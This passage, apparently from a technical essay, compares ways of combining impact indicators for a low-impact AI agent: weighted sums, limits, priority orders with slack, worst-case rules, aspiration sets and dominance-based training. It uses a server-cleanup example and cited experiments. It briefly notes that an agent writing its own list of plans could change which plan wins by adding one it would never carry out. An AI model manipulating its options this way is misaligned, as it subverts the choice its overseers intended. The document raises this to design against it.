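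Dropping dominated plans before dividing would remove E, but a Pareto-optimal plan can cause the same problem. Suppose the agent could take the server offline over a long holiday and compress everything. This plan scores (0, 60, 0) and is Pareto-optimal, because it loses no files and disturbs nobody. It also raises the largest number of hours to 60, so A, B and C get the same totals as they did with E, and B is chosen again.

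Rank reversal is especially concerning when the agent writes its own list of plans, because the agent could change which plan wins by adding one it would never carry out. Fixing the ranges in advance prevents this, for example by dividing the indicators by 1,000 files, 24 hours and the number of staff. But those ranges act as weights, so someone has to justify them.

### What happens to the weights in training

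Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used method for training language models, involves a similar division. The model makes several attempts at a task. The training program adds up the rewards for each attempt, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the training encourages that attempt.

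Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that this procedure erases differences between attempts. In an example with two pass-or-fail rewards and two attempts, the first attempt fails both. The second attempt's advantage is 0.71 whether it passes one or both, because passing both doubles the spread as well as the gap. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that many different reward vectors produce the same signal.

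Liu and colleagues therefore normalise each reward separately before adding them, which gives 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. This consistently worked better in their tests on tool use, mathematics and coding. But it has the same weakness as dividing by columns, because the effective weights depend on which attempts are in the group. If seven of eight attempts leave the files alone, the gap between deleting and not deleting counts about one and a half times as much as when only four do.

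Even fixed weights may not have the intended effect. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights are. Lu and Jiang's explanation is that a small training step improves an objective if the model's attempts with a high total score also tend to score high on that objective. If the easy objectives dominate the total, this link can weaken or reverse for the hard one, which then gets worse while the total improves.

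One study tested nine ways of combining accuracy, brevity and clarity on mathematics problems. With the model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine made the answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, and the ninth failed to learn. Under the plain weighted sum, accuracy ended at 0.358, down 0.149 from its peak. With the similar Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain weighted sum sacrificed accuracy in this way, although one other method failed to learn. The effect of a set of weights thus depends partly on the model. An agent trained with a heavy weight on lost files might still learn mainly to avoid interruptions, if those are easier to avoid.

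### A balanced plan that never wins

Some Pareto-optimal plans also can't be selected with any choice of weights. Suppose three plans have the impact vectors (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). The third is Pareto-optimal, and many people would choose it because it avoids both extremes. With weights w and 1 − w, the totals are 10(1 − w), 10w and 6. One of the first two is always 5 or less, so the third plan never has the lowest total.

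*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains the geometry. With two indicators, we can draw each plan as a point. The weights set the slope of a straight line, which we move outwards from zero impact, and the first plan it touches wins. Changing the slope can change which plan wins, but the line never first touches a plan in a dent between two others. Here, a plan with equal scores would have to score below 5 on each indicator to win. Between 5 and 10, it is still undominated but never wins outright.

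On the server, A, B and C each have the lowest total under some weights, so a weighted sum doesn't rule out any of them. But suppose the agent could also delete some of the old files and compress the rest, and that using two methods creates extra work, so this plan scores (70, 3.5, 5). None of the other plans dominates it, but for any positive weights, either A or B has a lower total. An administrator who wanted a compromise would therefore never find this plan by adjusting the weights.

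One reply is that the balanced plan isn't Pareto-optimal. A coin toss between (0, 10) and (10, 0) has an average score of (5, 5), which dominates (6, 6). Critch and Russell's proof that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum relies on letting the agent choose between policies at random. The reply holds for jobs that the agent repeats many times, but a single toss still ends in one of the two extremes.

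Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured how many solutions weighted sums miss in practice. In their first test, Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine looks for treasure in a small simulated sea. More valuable treasures lie further away, and the submarine loses a point for each step. The version they used has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, and all but the two at the ends lie in a dent in the Pareto front. They trained agents with 11 sets of weights for 400,000 steps each and averaged the results over ten trials.

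The weighted sum found two of the ten solutions, the nearest and furthest treasures. Chebyshev scalarisation, a non-linear rule that scores a plan only by its largest weighted distance from an ideal point, found three. Pareto Q-learning, which learns many solutions at once without weights, found nine. A standard quality measure, the volume of scores that the solutions dominate, was only slightly lower for the weighted sum (778) than for Pareto Q-learning (802), so that measure alone would not reveal that the weighted sum had missed eight solutions.

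The geometry of the Pareto front explains the weighted sum's result but not Chebyshev's, since the Chebyshev rule can select plans in a dent in the front. Shah and Jeewa observed that agents using either rule found solutions during training and then lost them, so part of the failure comes from the learning process.

Their second test had three objectives and 64 sets of weights, and nobody knows its full Pareto set. The weighted sum found more solutions than Chebyshev (12 versus 9 in the paper's table, but 14 versus 11 in its text). Pareto Q-learning couldn't handle the larger number of states. Two small simulations can't show how common dents are in real tasks, but a designer usually doesn't know in advance whether a task has them.

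### "Just a more complicated single objective"

Some people object that keeping the indicators apart makes no difference, because whatever rule S the agent applies to the impact vector V, it is minimising the single objective S(V). The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made the related argument in 2021 that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) also acknowledges the reply that a carefully engineered single reward might be enough.

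Much of this is right. If there are finitely many plans and a rule ranks them all, we can number them from best to worst and have the agent minimise that number. Skalse and Abate also note that for any deterministic policy whose actions depend only on the current state, some ordinary reward makes that policy optimal. For example, the reward could give the agent one point each time it takes the action the policy would take. But to write down that reward, the designer must already know which plan to choose.

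The objection is weaker when the designer wants to permit several plans. Suppose the agent deals with two folders in turn and can compress or move each. The company accepts compressing both or moving both, but not one of each, because colleagues would then have to learn two procedures. Let c₁ and m₁ be the rewards for compressing and moving the first folder, and c₂ and m₂ the rewards for the second. Both accepted plans must have the highest total, T, so c₁ + c₂ = m₁ + m₂ = T. The totals of the two mixed plans, c₁ + m₂ and m₁ + c₂, then add up to 2T, so at least one of them also reaches T. The agent may therefore choose a plan that the company rejects. The designer can fix this by including what happened to the first folder in the state, but each fix like this makes the learning problem larger.

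Rules about what the agent could do are harder still to express as a single reward. Skalse and Abate give the example of instructing the agent to always be able to return to its starting state, which is similar to relative reachability. They proved that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies as such a rule does, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the rule is trivial. On the server, the designer would have to work out a new reward whenever someone changed the system.

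The larger loss comes from discarding the separate indicator values. With the weights 1/10/5, plan C totals 65, as does a plan whose only effect is to lose 65 files. If the agent stores only totals, nobody can tell afterwards which of these happened, or apply new weights if the company decides that old files matter less than it thought. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Silver and his co-authors, points out that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt to new priorities almost at once, while one trained on only a single reward has no basis for doing so.

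They add that separate scores can help an agent recognise an unfamiliar trade-off. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damaged products. A system with separate objectives could detect that it is unsure which trade-off people would want, and then ask someone or shut down safely.

Vamplew and colleagues grant that a single objective can lead to several. Natural selection favours only reproduction, yet it produced animals with separate drives such as hunger and thirst. An AI system trained on a single reward might likewise develop several internal signals. But designers would have to find and interpret those signals, and it seems much easier to build in the ones they want. If the system computes V, stores it and only then applies S, it keeps all the information a person needs to check or change the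 choice, and it hardly matters whether we call the result one objective or several.

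## Limits, priorities and worst-case rules

The rule S can be a weighted sum, but other rules can compare impact vectors without a fixed rate of exchange between lost files, hours and disturbed users. Somebody still has to supply a limit, an order or a scale for these rules, and the plan chosen for the server often depends on that input.

### A limit on each indicator

The simplest of these rules sets a maximum for each indicator and discards every plan that exceeds one. It doesn't require anyone to decide how many deleted files are as bad as an hour of interruption. Suppose the company allows at most 4 hours of interruption and 5 disturbed users. Plan B (compress in place) interrupts the service for 6 hours and plan C (move data) disturbs 9 users, so only plan A (delete old files) remains of the three Pareto-optimal plans.

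But this choice did not take the 120 lost files into account. Plan W, which deletes 40,000 files while their owners are on leave, also meets both limits, so every indicator that could go badly wrong needs its own limit. Plan D (clear caches) meets both limits too, even though A dominates it. The agent also needs a second rule to choose among the plans that pass, because limits alone don't rank A above D.

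A limit of 100 lost files would remove W, but it would also remove A, leaving no acceptable plan. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, describe how a planner by Zhang, Durfee and Singh handles this. The planner first treats every feature of the environment as locked if it is unsure whether people would mind a change. It goes ahead if it can do the task without changing those features, and otherwise asks a human which ones it may change. A later version stops operating if it finds that side effects are unavoidable. Saisubramanian and colleagues count this as a drawback, since they want an agent to finish its job with as little harm as possible. But if the agent handles other people's files, stopping seems a fairly good way for it to fail.

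Limits can select balanced plans that a weighted sum misses. The plan that deletes some files and compresses the rest scores 70 files, 3.5 hours and 5 users, and no set of positive weights would select it. It meets limits of 100 files, 4 hours and 5 users, while A, B and C each exceed at least one of them.

The strict cutoff at each limit is harder to defend. Suppose a compression job with unusually few side effects would score (0, 4.1, 0). Under the original limits of 4 hours and 5 users, the agent would reject it for exceeding the time limit by six minutes and delete 120 files instead.

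### An order of priority

Strict priority requires ranking the indicators by importance instead of setting limits on them. The agent compares plans on the most important indicator and uses the next one only to break ties. This is also called a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then the second.

If lost files come first, B and C tie at zero, so the agent rules out A. It then picks B if disturbed users come next, or C if hours come next. If disturbed users come first, it picks A, or W if that plan is available. As long as the order includes every indicator, the chosen plan is Pareto-optimal. Unlike a set of limits, the order never rules out every plan.

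Lower priorities have too little influence. Suppose compression would destroy one corrupted file, so that B scores (1, 6, 4). With files first, C now wins, and it would still win if it disturbed 900 users. Forecasts make this worse, because ties are rare when the scores are averages. If the agent expects to lose 0.01 files under C and 0.02 under B, it chooses C because of this tiny and probably meaningless difference, without considering the other indicators.

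### Priority with slack

A common remedy is slack, the amount of performance on a higher priority that the agent may give up to do better on a lower one. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) applies slack to an agent whose first priority is its task and whose second is avoiding side effects. The agent works out the best possible result on the task, keeps every plan that falls short of it by no more than the slack δ, and picks the one with the smallest side effects.

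In a task with many steps, the agent applies the slack to its choice of actions. In state s, it may choose an action a for the next objective only if

max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ

where Q₁(s, a) is the total task reward the agent can expect after taking the action, the maximum runs over all available actions a′, and γ is the discount factor. The factor (1 − γ) keeps the total loss within δ. If the agent gives up η at every step, the discounted total is η + γη + γ²η + …, which equals η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and a slack of 10, the agent can give up 0.5 per step. It therefore can't take a single detour that costs 3, although 3 is well within the total.

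In their longer paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues show how to calculate the slack, δ, that the agent needs. It is the difference between the results of solving the task with all actions available and with every harmful action disabled. For example, if a robot can push a box to its goal in 20 steps over a rug or 23 steps around it, δ is 3 steps. Because δ is in the task's own units, a user can judge whether a clean rug is worth three extra steps. If the task is impossible without harm, δ is infinite and someone has to choose a finite value.

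They tested this on two simulated tasks, each in a 15-by-15 grid. In one, a robot pushes a box as quickly as it can, and some surfaces suffer mild damage (a penalty of 5) or severe damage (10) when it crosses them. In the other, a car splashes water if it drives through a puddle at high speed, and the damage is severe if a pedestrian is near. The agents started with no information about these side effects and learned the penalties from simulated human feedback or by exploring. The calculated slack was typically within 15% of the cost of the task. When the researchers allowed the agents between 40% and 100% of that slack, damage tended to fall as the allowance rose, and the cost of the task barely changed.

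An agent that used a weighted sum with penalties learned from random queries did poorly, no matter how much feedback it received. When it knew the penalties exactly, it did far better, sometimes about as well as the best possible agent. So the weighted sum's main weakness in these tests was its greater sensitivity to errors in the learned penalties. The tests used only weights between 0.1 and 0.9, and a larger weight might have helped.

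The agent uses all its slack, even for a small reduction in side effects. In an example from the paper, giving up a quarter of the best task result leaves a side-effect penalty of 3, and giving up half removes it. Many users would accept the penalty of 3 to keep the extra quarter. A more serious limitation is that the agent puts the task first. If the slack is too small to avoid some harm, the agent causes it, so Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

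The same rule can rank the indicators themselves. Suppose lost files come first, with a slack of 120, and disturbed users come second. The fewest files any plan loses is zero, so A, B and C all pass, and the agent chooses A because it disturbs only one user. With a slack of 119, A fails and the agent chooses B. This is close to a limit on lost files, except that the agent measures the slack from the best available plan, so at least one plan always passes.

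When slack is counted from the best plan, adding a plan that the agent doesn't choose can change which plan it does choose. Suppose the first priority is to avoid disturbing users, with a slack of three, and the second is to avoid losing files. The best of plans A to D disturbs one user, so plans that disturb up to four are allowed, and the agent chooses B because B loses no files. Now add plan W, which disturbs nobody. The limit drops to three users, which rules out B, and the agent chooses A, which loses 120 files. Dividing each column by its largest value has the same defect.

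### Priorities that depend on the context

One priority order may not suit every situation. An interruption at noon is worse than one at midnight, so the administrator might put hours first by day and files first by night. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) presents a planner for cases like this. In one example, a car puts pedestrian safety first in busy streets, travel time first on the highway and smooth surfaces first in a construction zone.

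The planner computes a separate policy for each context, as if that context applied everywhere, then combines them by using each policy only where its context applies. The combined policy may loop without reaching the goal. On the server, the night policy might take a folder offline to compress it, and the day policy might restore it in the morning to keep the service running, so the job would never finish. The planner therefore checks whether the agent can reach its goal from every state. If it can't, the planner recalculates the policy for the least important context involved while keeping the policies for more important contexts fixed, and adds further contexts to the recalculation until the goal is reachable.

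The researchers tested the planner on a simulated underwater robot, a warehouse robot and a taxi. Without the repair step, the agents reached their goals in 88%, 83% and 95% of trials, respectively. With it, they reached them in every trial. When another version of the planner used ten expert demonstrations to infer which context applied where, the success rates were 97%, 96% and only 63%, and the taxi's results varied very widely between trials.

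Some states, such as a bumpy road in a busy town, belong to several contexts, so the designer must also rank the contexts. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these rankings is an ethical as well as a technical matter.

### The worst indicator

A worst-case rule, or maximin, picks the plan whose worst indicator is least bad. The indicators need a common scale, because otherwise we can't compare 120 lost files with six hours of interruption. The Chebyshev rule from the discussion of weighted sums works this way, with zero impact as the ideal point.

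We can set the scale by choosing an amount of each indicator so that all the amounts are equally bad, then dividing each indicator's score by its amount. The table shows each plan's worst result under three scales.

| Equally bad amounts (files / hours / users) | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 8 / 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | A |
| 100 / 12 / 10 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | B |
| 100 / 6 / 20 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.45 | C |

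If we divide each score by the largest value in its column (120 files, 6 hours and 9 users), A, B and C all get a worst result of 1, since each has the worst score on one indicator. Worst-case rules favour compromises like the balanced plan (70, 3.5, 5), which beats all three with a worst result of 0.58.

Worst-case rules also ignore everything except the worst indicator. On the same scale, a plan that scores (100, 6, 8) ties with B because both have a worst score of 1, although it loses 100 more files and disturbs twice as many people.

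Soft worst-case rules avoid this by counting every indicator, but with a weight that rises as the indicator gets worse. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, propose several. Their most successful rule transforms each objective x, for which more is better, and adds up the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) otherwise.

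Each additional unit of gain adds fewer points than the one before, and each additional unit of loss takes away more. An impact of v units is a loss, so x = −v and the agent loses exp(v) − 1 points. That is 1.7 points for one unit, 6.4 for two and 19.1 for three.

In the server example, suppose a unit is 120 files, 6 hours or 9 users. The soft rule then gives plan A a penalty of 1.84 points and the balanced plan 2.33, so it selects A. If a unit is a third as large (40 files, 2 hours or 3 users), the penalties are 19.5 points for A and 13.8 for the balanced plan, so it selects the balanced plan. The relative importance of the indicators is the same in both cases, so a weighted sum would rank the plans the same way with either unit. Under the soft rule, however, a smaller unit also makes the agent avoid extremes more strongly.

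### Four grid worlds from 2021

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already suggested that agents should limit their impact. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, were the first to test this idea as an explicitly multi-objective problem. They compared several non-linear rules, all based on an order of priority, with an agent that pursued only its task reward.

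The impact measure here is a potential, a number that depends only on the current state. At each step, the agent receives the change in this number. It loses a point if it opens a door and regains the point if it closes the door, so only the final state affects its total for the task. This permits offsetting, where the agent undoes its earlier effects, which is welcome here because nobody relies on the door being open.

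Smith and colleagues describe the four simulated worlds:

- **Doors.** The agent can take a direct route through doors, which takes 6 moves if it leaves them open and 8 if it closes them, or walk around in 10 moves.
- **Sokoban.** As in the box-pushing simulation described earlier, the quick route wedges a box in a corner for good.
- **Unbreakable Bottles.** The agent delivers two bottles and may drop one on the way when it carries both. It can pick a dropped bottle up again.
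- **Breakable Bottles.** The task is the same, but a dropped bottle breaks.

In each world, a performance score hidden from the agent also subtracts points for damage, such as 50 for every bottle left on the floor.

Smith and colleagues reran one of the 2021 rules, a priority with a threshold, and compared it with an equally weighted sum and their own soft worst-case rule. Under the priority rule, the agent first brings its impact to an acceptable level and only then maximises its task reward. Saisubramanian and colleagues use the reverse order. Smith and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated each test 100 times. The table gives the average hidden score during learning and, after the slash, once learning was complete.

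| World | Weighted sum | Threshold | Soft worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | −0.5 / 25.0 | 3.9 / 43.0 | 4.4 / 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −15.0 / −4.0 | 10.8 / 40.0 | −10.3 / 4.4 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 28.8 / 43.7 | 27.1 / 43.6 | 28.0 / 43.6 |
| Breakable Bottles | 1.5 / 27.4 | 1.8 / 36.0 | 6.5 / 36.0 |

After learning, the threshold rule was the best or nearly the best in every world. The weighted sum did badly in Doors because leaving the doors open saves two moves, worth two points, and adds only one point of impact, so the agent leaves them open. This problem comes more from the choice of weight than from using a weighted sum. When the researchers multiplied the impact by 100, the weighted sum matched the best results in all four worlds. The non-linear rules mostly reduced the need to find a good weight, though the soft rule also needed a larger weight in Sokoban.

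The threshold method also depends on scale. When the researchers divided the impact by ten, its final score fell to 25 in Doors and −4 in Sokoban, as low as under the weighted sum, presumably because the damage no longer crossed the threshold. Changing the scale of the task reward made almost no difference, because the agent never trades that reward against impact above the threshold. Smith and colleagues had expected their soft rule to cope better with changes of scale, but the results were mixed.

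The threshold agents' best-known failure is that they sometimes stop doing anything useful. An agent that is still learning takes many random actions, and in Breakable Bottles these make every way of finishing the delivery look too risky. Until the agent can meet the threshold, the task has almost no weight in its choices, so it has little incentive to continue. In some runs of the experiment, progress on the task stalled around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000, when random actions had become rare. The soft rule always gives the task some weight, and agents using it learned faster. To test this explanation, Smith and colleagues rounded the values that the soft rule uses to increasingly coarse steps. The agents generally did worse, and with the coarsest steps they did much worse than the threshold agents.

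For an agent that can do serious damage, stalling may be better than learning by causing harm. Smith and colleagues concede this for cases where impact is a safety concern and the task is optional.

Vamplew and colleagues also found that non-linear rules are sensitive to noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are equally harmless, but the agent estimates their impact at 0.01 and 0.02. The error hardly changes a weighted sum, but a strict order of priority or a threshold of 0.015 would make the agent pick the first action, however much better the second is for the task. In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues later studied this problem in environments with random outcomes. They also studied a problem that comes from choosing each action locally. If a limit applies to the whole job, whether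 one more deletion is acceptable depends on how many files the agent has already deleted, and the current state may not include that information. They tried changing the rewards and the learning algorithm.

These worlds have only a handful of squares and actions, while agents now work on real servers, so the scores in the table are mainly of historical interest. But an agent of any size can stall when it doesn't yet know how to meet a threshold.

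### A region for the average

Limits on separate indicators define a box in the space of impact vectors. Dima and colleagues allow any convex region, meaning one without dents or holes, and call it an aspiration set. The agent must keep its expected totals inside this set. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. The user accepts any mix of the two fruits, so the agent doesn't need to know how many oranges an apple is worth.

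The algorithm first picks a few reference policies, one more than the number of measurements. Their expected totals are the corners of a simplex (a triangle if there are two measurements), which has to overlap the aspiration set. At each step, the agent then does the following:

1. It picks one candidate action freely from all available actions.
2. For each corner, it picks another action that can pull the expected totals towards that corner.
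3. It works out the totals to aim for after each candidate, by shifting the current region and shrinking it where necessary.
4. It chooses probabilities for the candidates so that the average stays inside the region, and makes the freely chosen action as likely as possible.
5. It draws an action, observes what happens and continues with the region that belongs to the new state.

With a single measurement, the calculation is easy. Suppose the expected total should be 10, the freely chosen action leads to 14, and a counteracting action leads to 8. The agent takes the free action with probability 1/3 and the counteracting action with probability 2/3, since 1/3 × 14 + 2/3 × 8 = 10.

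Because step 1 leaves the choice free, the agent can apply safety criteria, such as avoiding states from which it could cause great disorder. An agent that maximises a score can apply such criteria only when several actions tie for the best. The drawback is that all points in the region count as equally good. An agent with an aspiration of at most 60 lost files may lose 59 when it could have lost none, unless one of the extra criteria prevents it.

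The guarantee also covers only averages. Suppose the region allows up to 60 lost files, 4 hours of interruption and 5 disturbed users. Plans A, B and C all lie outside it, but the earlier coin toss between A and B lies inside, with an average of (60, 3, 2.5). Any probability of A between one third and one half keeps the average inside the region, and the agent can use the safety criteria to choose within that range. But every run ends with either 120 lost files or 6 hours of interruption, so each run breaks one of the limits even though the average satisfies them all.

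Dima and colleagues mention a special case that helps with this, in which the measurements record whether certain events happen, so their averages are probabilities. The company could require, for instance, that the chance of losing more than 60 files stays below 5%, which rules out the coin toss. Someone has to choose both the 60-file threshold and the 5% limit.

The method needs a complete model of an environment in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. Computation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions. The difficulty of finding reference policies may grow the slowest. In random test environments, the number of attempts needed to find them grew roughly in proportion to the number of measurements, but the researchers couldn't prove that it always does.

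### Learning from dominance alone

All of these rules eventually choose between A and B. Developers could instead train the agent only on comparisons in which one option dominates the other. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method for language models that must pass several tests at once.

The model writes several programs for the same prompt, and a checker records which tests each one passes. Suppose three programs score (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), where 1 is a pass. The first dominates the third, but dominance doesn't rank the second against either of them. A reward for the share of tests passed would rank the first program above the second, while a reward only for passing every test would treat all three as equal failures.

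The method gives each answer y the score

s(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives this answer, π_ref(y) is the same probability for a fixed reference model, and β sets the scale. A standard formula turns the scores into a probability for each possible ranking. Training then raises the total probability of all rankings that agree with the known comparisons. In the example, three of the six rankings put the first program above the third, and their probabilities add up to

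exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₃)).

The second program's score cancels out, so this group of answers doesn't teach the model anything about where it belongs.

Yamashita and colleagues first tried the method on a small programming puzzle with 60 tests. In every run, it reached a 90% chance of producing a fully correct program after about 100,000 attempts. Training that rewarded only passing every test never reached that level in 512,000 attempts, and training that rewarded the share of tests passed did so in 7 of 15 runs. An average can hide a requirement that the model almost never meets. In one version of the puzzle, training on the share of tests passed produced programs that passed 98% of the tests on average but had only a 0.03% chance of passing one particular test.

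On a standard set of short programming problems, a small language model completely solved 44.7% after this training and 42.5% after training on the share of tests passed. A larger model solved 67.9% and 66.6%, respectively. This training achieved these modest gains without using any weights.

Impact indicators are harder to handle than tests, because an answer can pass every test, leaving no trade-off, whereas no plan that frees the space on the server scores zero on every indicator. Suppose the agent proposes plans A, B, C and D, and the only known comparison is that A dominates D. Training then makes A more likely and D less likely. A also becomes more likely relative to B and C, although nobody judged it better than either, only because the group happened to include a worse version of A. Training also does nothing to discourage W, because none of these plans dominates it.

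Yamashita and colleagues point out that a group of answers gives no signal if none of them dominates another. This will be common when there are many indicators. Among eight plans with independent random scores on three indicators, there are on average seven pairs in which one plan dominates the other. With ten indicators the average falls to about 0.05, so at most about one group in twenty would give the agent any signal.

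### Where the exchange rate went

The rules differ in how many lost files they treat as equivalent to an extra hour of interruption. This number is constant under a fixed set of weights, but under the other rules it varies from case to case and is often zero or infinite.

| Rule | What an extra hour counts for | Where the judgement sits |
|---|---|---|
| At most 4 hours | nothing up to 4 hours, more than any number of files beyond that | the limit |
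| Files first, then hours | less than a single file | the order |
| Files first with a slack of 120, then hours | avoiding it justifies losing files until the total is 120 above the minimum, and none after that | the order and the slack |
| Worst indicator, with 100 files as bad as 12 hours | about 8 files if files and hours are the two worst indicators, otherwise possibly nothing | the scale |
| Soft worst-case | more with every hour already lost | the scale, including the size of the unit |
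| Region for the average | nothing inside the region, more than any number of files outside it | the boundary |
| Dominance alone | no set amount | the starting model and the plans it happens to propose |

Few people would endorse a rate of zero or infinity if asked directly. Still, limits are often the easiest of these judgements to defend, because they can have a basis outside the table. If the server has a maintenance window from midnight to four, the company has already accepted four hours of interruption, and the administrator can look that figure up. A limit on lost files is harder to find in a contract, so someone would have to set it.

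## Handing the Pareto set to a human

An administrator may not know how many lost files are as bad as an hour of interruption, but may still be able to open the folder and see that these 120 files should be kept. So the company can have the agent show the Pareto-optimal plans to a person, who picks one, instead of fixing weights or limits in advance. The person's choice applies only to the current job, whereas a fixed weight would also affect which plans are chosen for jobs that nobody has looked at.

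### From plans to a recorded choice

On the server, the procedure could go like this:

1. The agent generates plans that free 500 GB, and a separate program forecasts each plan's impact vector.
2. The program drops the dominated plans, such as plan D.
3. If many plans are left, the program thins them to a shortlist.
4. It shows the shortlist, with inaction as an extra option, and spells out the trade-offs. Choosing C over B, for example, saves four hours of interruption but disturbs five more users.
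5. A person picks a plan, asks for other plans or cancels the job.
6. The program records the choice, the reason for it, the forecasts and the plans that the person didn't see.

Dropping dominated plans is safe only if less of each impact is always better. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026) works through six design problems with assumed preferences. In three of them, the design with the highest combined preference was not on any Pareto front, whichever measures were maximised or minimised. This can happen when people want a moderate amount of something. For instance, an administrator who has been putting off a restart might prefer half an hour of interruption to none. The program should therefore check with the administrator that less is better on each indicator before it drops any plans.

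The record shows who accepted which damage. It can also give some help with later choices, but a choice alone doesn't show whether the administrator preferred the plan or just picked one. Wang doubts that most people can reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, so adding an "incommensurable" box to the form wouldn't help much. A reason in the administrator's own words, such as "nobody needs the server tonight", is probably more useful, since the next administrator can check whether it still applies.

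### Thinning the list

With 1,000 random plans and three indicators, about 29 plans are Pareto-optimal, which is too many to compare carefully. Boehmer and Wittmann (2025), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, study three rules for cutting such a list to a fixed length:

- Uniformity makes the two most similar plans on the shortlist as different as possible.
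- Coverage keeps every omitted plan as close as possible to some plan on the shortlist.
- Directed coverage, which they introduce, does the same but counts only the indicators on which the omitted plan is better.

For impacts, the cost of showing plan s instead of plan a under directed coverage is

Σ_i max(v_i(s) − v_i(a), 0)

and the best shortlist is the one that makes the largest such cost as small as possible, if each omitted plan is compared with its best substitute. The other two rules use the full difference on every indicator. All three need a common scale, so the choice of scale affects the shortlist just as it affects a weighted sum.

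Suppose the administrator wants to see only two plans, and the program divides the scores by 120 files, 6 hours and 9 users. The candidates are A, B, C and the balanced plan (70, 3.5, 5). The last column shows the case where the agent has also proposed plan W, which deletes 40,000 files.

| Rule | Shortlist without W | Shortlist with W |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | A and B | B and W |
| Coverage | A and B | W and the balanced plan |
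| Directed coverage | A and C | A and C |

Without W on the list, the choice of rule determines whether the administrator is shown a plan to compress the data or a plan to move it. When W is included, uniformity and coverage both select it because it differs so much from the other plans. Directed coverage omits W because A is nearly as good on the only indicator where W does better.

Boehmer and Wittmann also proved that selecting plans by uniformity or coverage can drop a plan because it has improved. Suppose a faster program cuts plan B's interruption from six hours to five. On the same scale, B is now closer to A than C is, so selecting by uniformity replaces B with C. Selecting by directed coverage never drops a plan because it has improved. Directed coverage seems the best of the three for choosing between impacts, where variety has no value in itself.

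For large problems with three or more objectives, finding the best shortlist under uniformity or coverage is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case. But here a program can try all 23,751 ways to choose four plans out of 29.

### Choosing from a finished set or steering the search

People can state their preferences before, during or after the search for plans. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) reviews the tools that help them do so. It cites research suggesting that people often work out their preferences only when they face a choice. This is a reason not to ask for weights at the start.

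A study of liver transplants by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues (2020), which Wang summarises, shows how a finished set can help people choose a policy. Sharing donated livers over a wider area gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but longer transport puts the organs at risk. The researchers used historical US data to simulate hundreds of allocation policies from seven families. One policy, for example, ranks all candidates in the country by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. For each policy, they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and how severely ill the recipients were. They plotted the results as trade-off curves, which show the dominated policies, and left the choice among the others to policymakers.

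In radiotherapy, clinicians often explore the Pareto-optimal plans interactively instead. They want a high dose in the tumour and low doses in nearby organs, such as the bladder and rectum when they treat the prostate. Planning software can calculate a range of Pareto-optimal treatments and give the clinician a slider for each goal. Lowering the dose to the rectum may raise the dose to the bladder or underdose part of the tumour. The clinician sees these effects immediately and stops when no further change seems likely to do more good than harm.

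Users can steer the search without sliders. *ParetoChat* (2026) presents an interface in which a language model turns the user's requests into searches. In one session on a transport problem, the user first asked for a balanced solution, then explored the extremes of delivery delay and pickup duration, and finally moved between intermediate solutions by referring to earlier ones. The user decides what to request, save and compare, which fits reports that decision-makers want to stay in the "driver's seat". In *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (2025), people move up to three elements of a screen layout without naming any objective. The program infers from these moves which objectives matter to them and searches again.

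An administrator who steers reads fewer plans but may never ask about the region where the best compromise lies. A finished set avoids this problem if it is short enough to read. According to Osika and colleagues, the set can contain hundreds of solutions when there are five objectives, and even three or four objectives can be overwhelming. A common chart for such sets has one vertical axis per objective and one line per solution, and it is hard to read when there are many solutions.

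There is little evidence on how well people choose with any of these tools. Osika and colleagues found few systematic studies of who the decision-makers are or what help they need, and say much of the work relies on researchers' assumptions. One exception is a 2022 experiment by Bianchi Dy and colleagues, which compared four kinds of chart and tested how the number of options, the number of dimensions and people's experience affected speed and accuracy. It found a limit to how many dimensions a person can consider at once. The ParetoChat session is a useful illustration, but it can't show whether the user chose better than they would have from a plain table.

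### Asking which changes are acceptable

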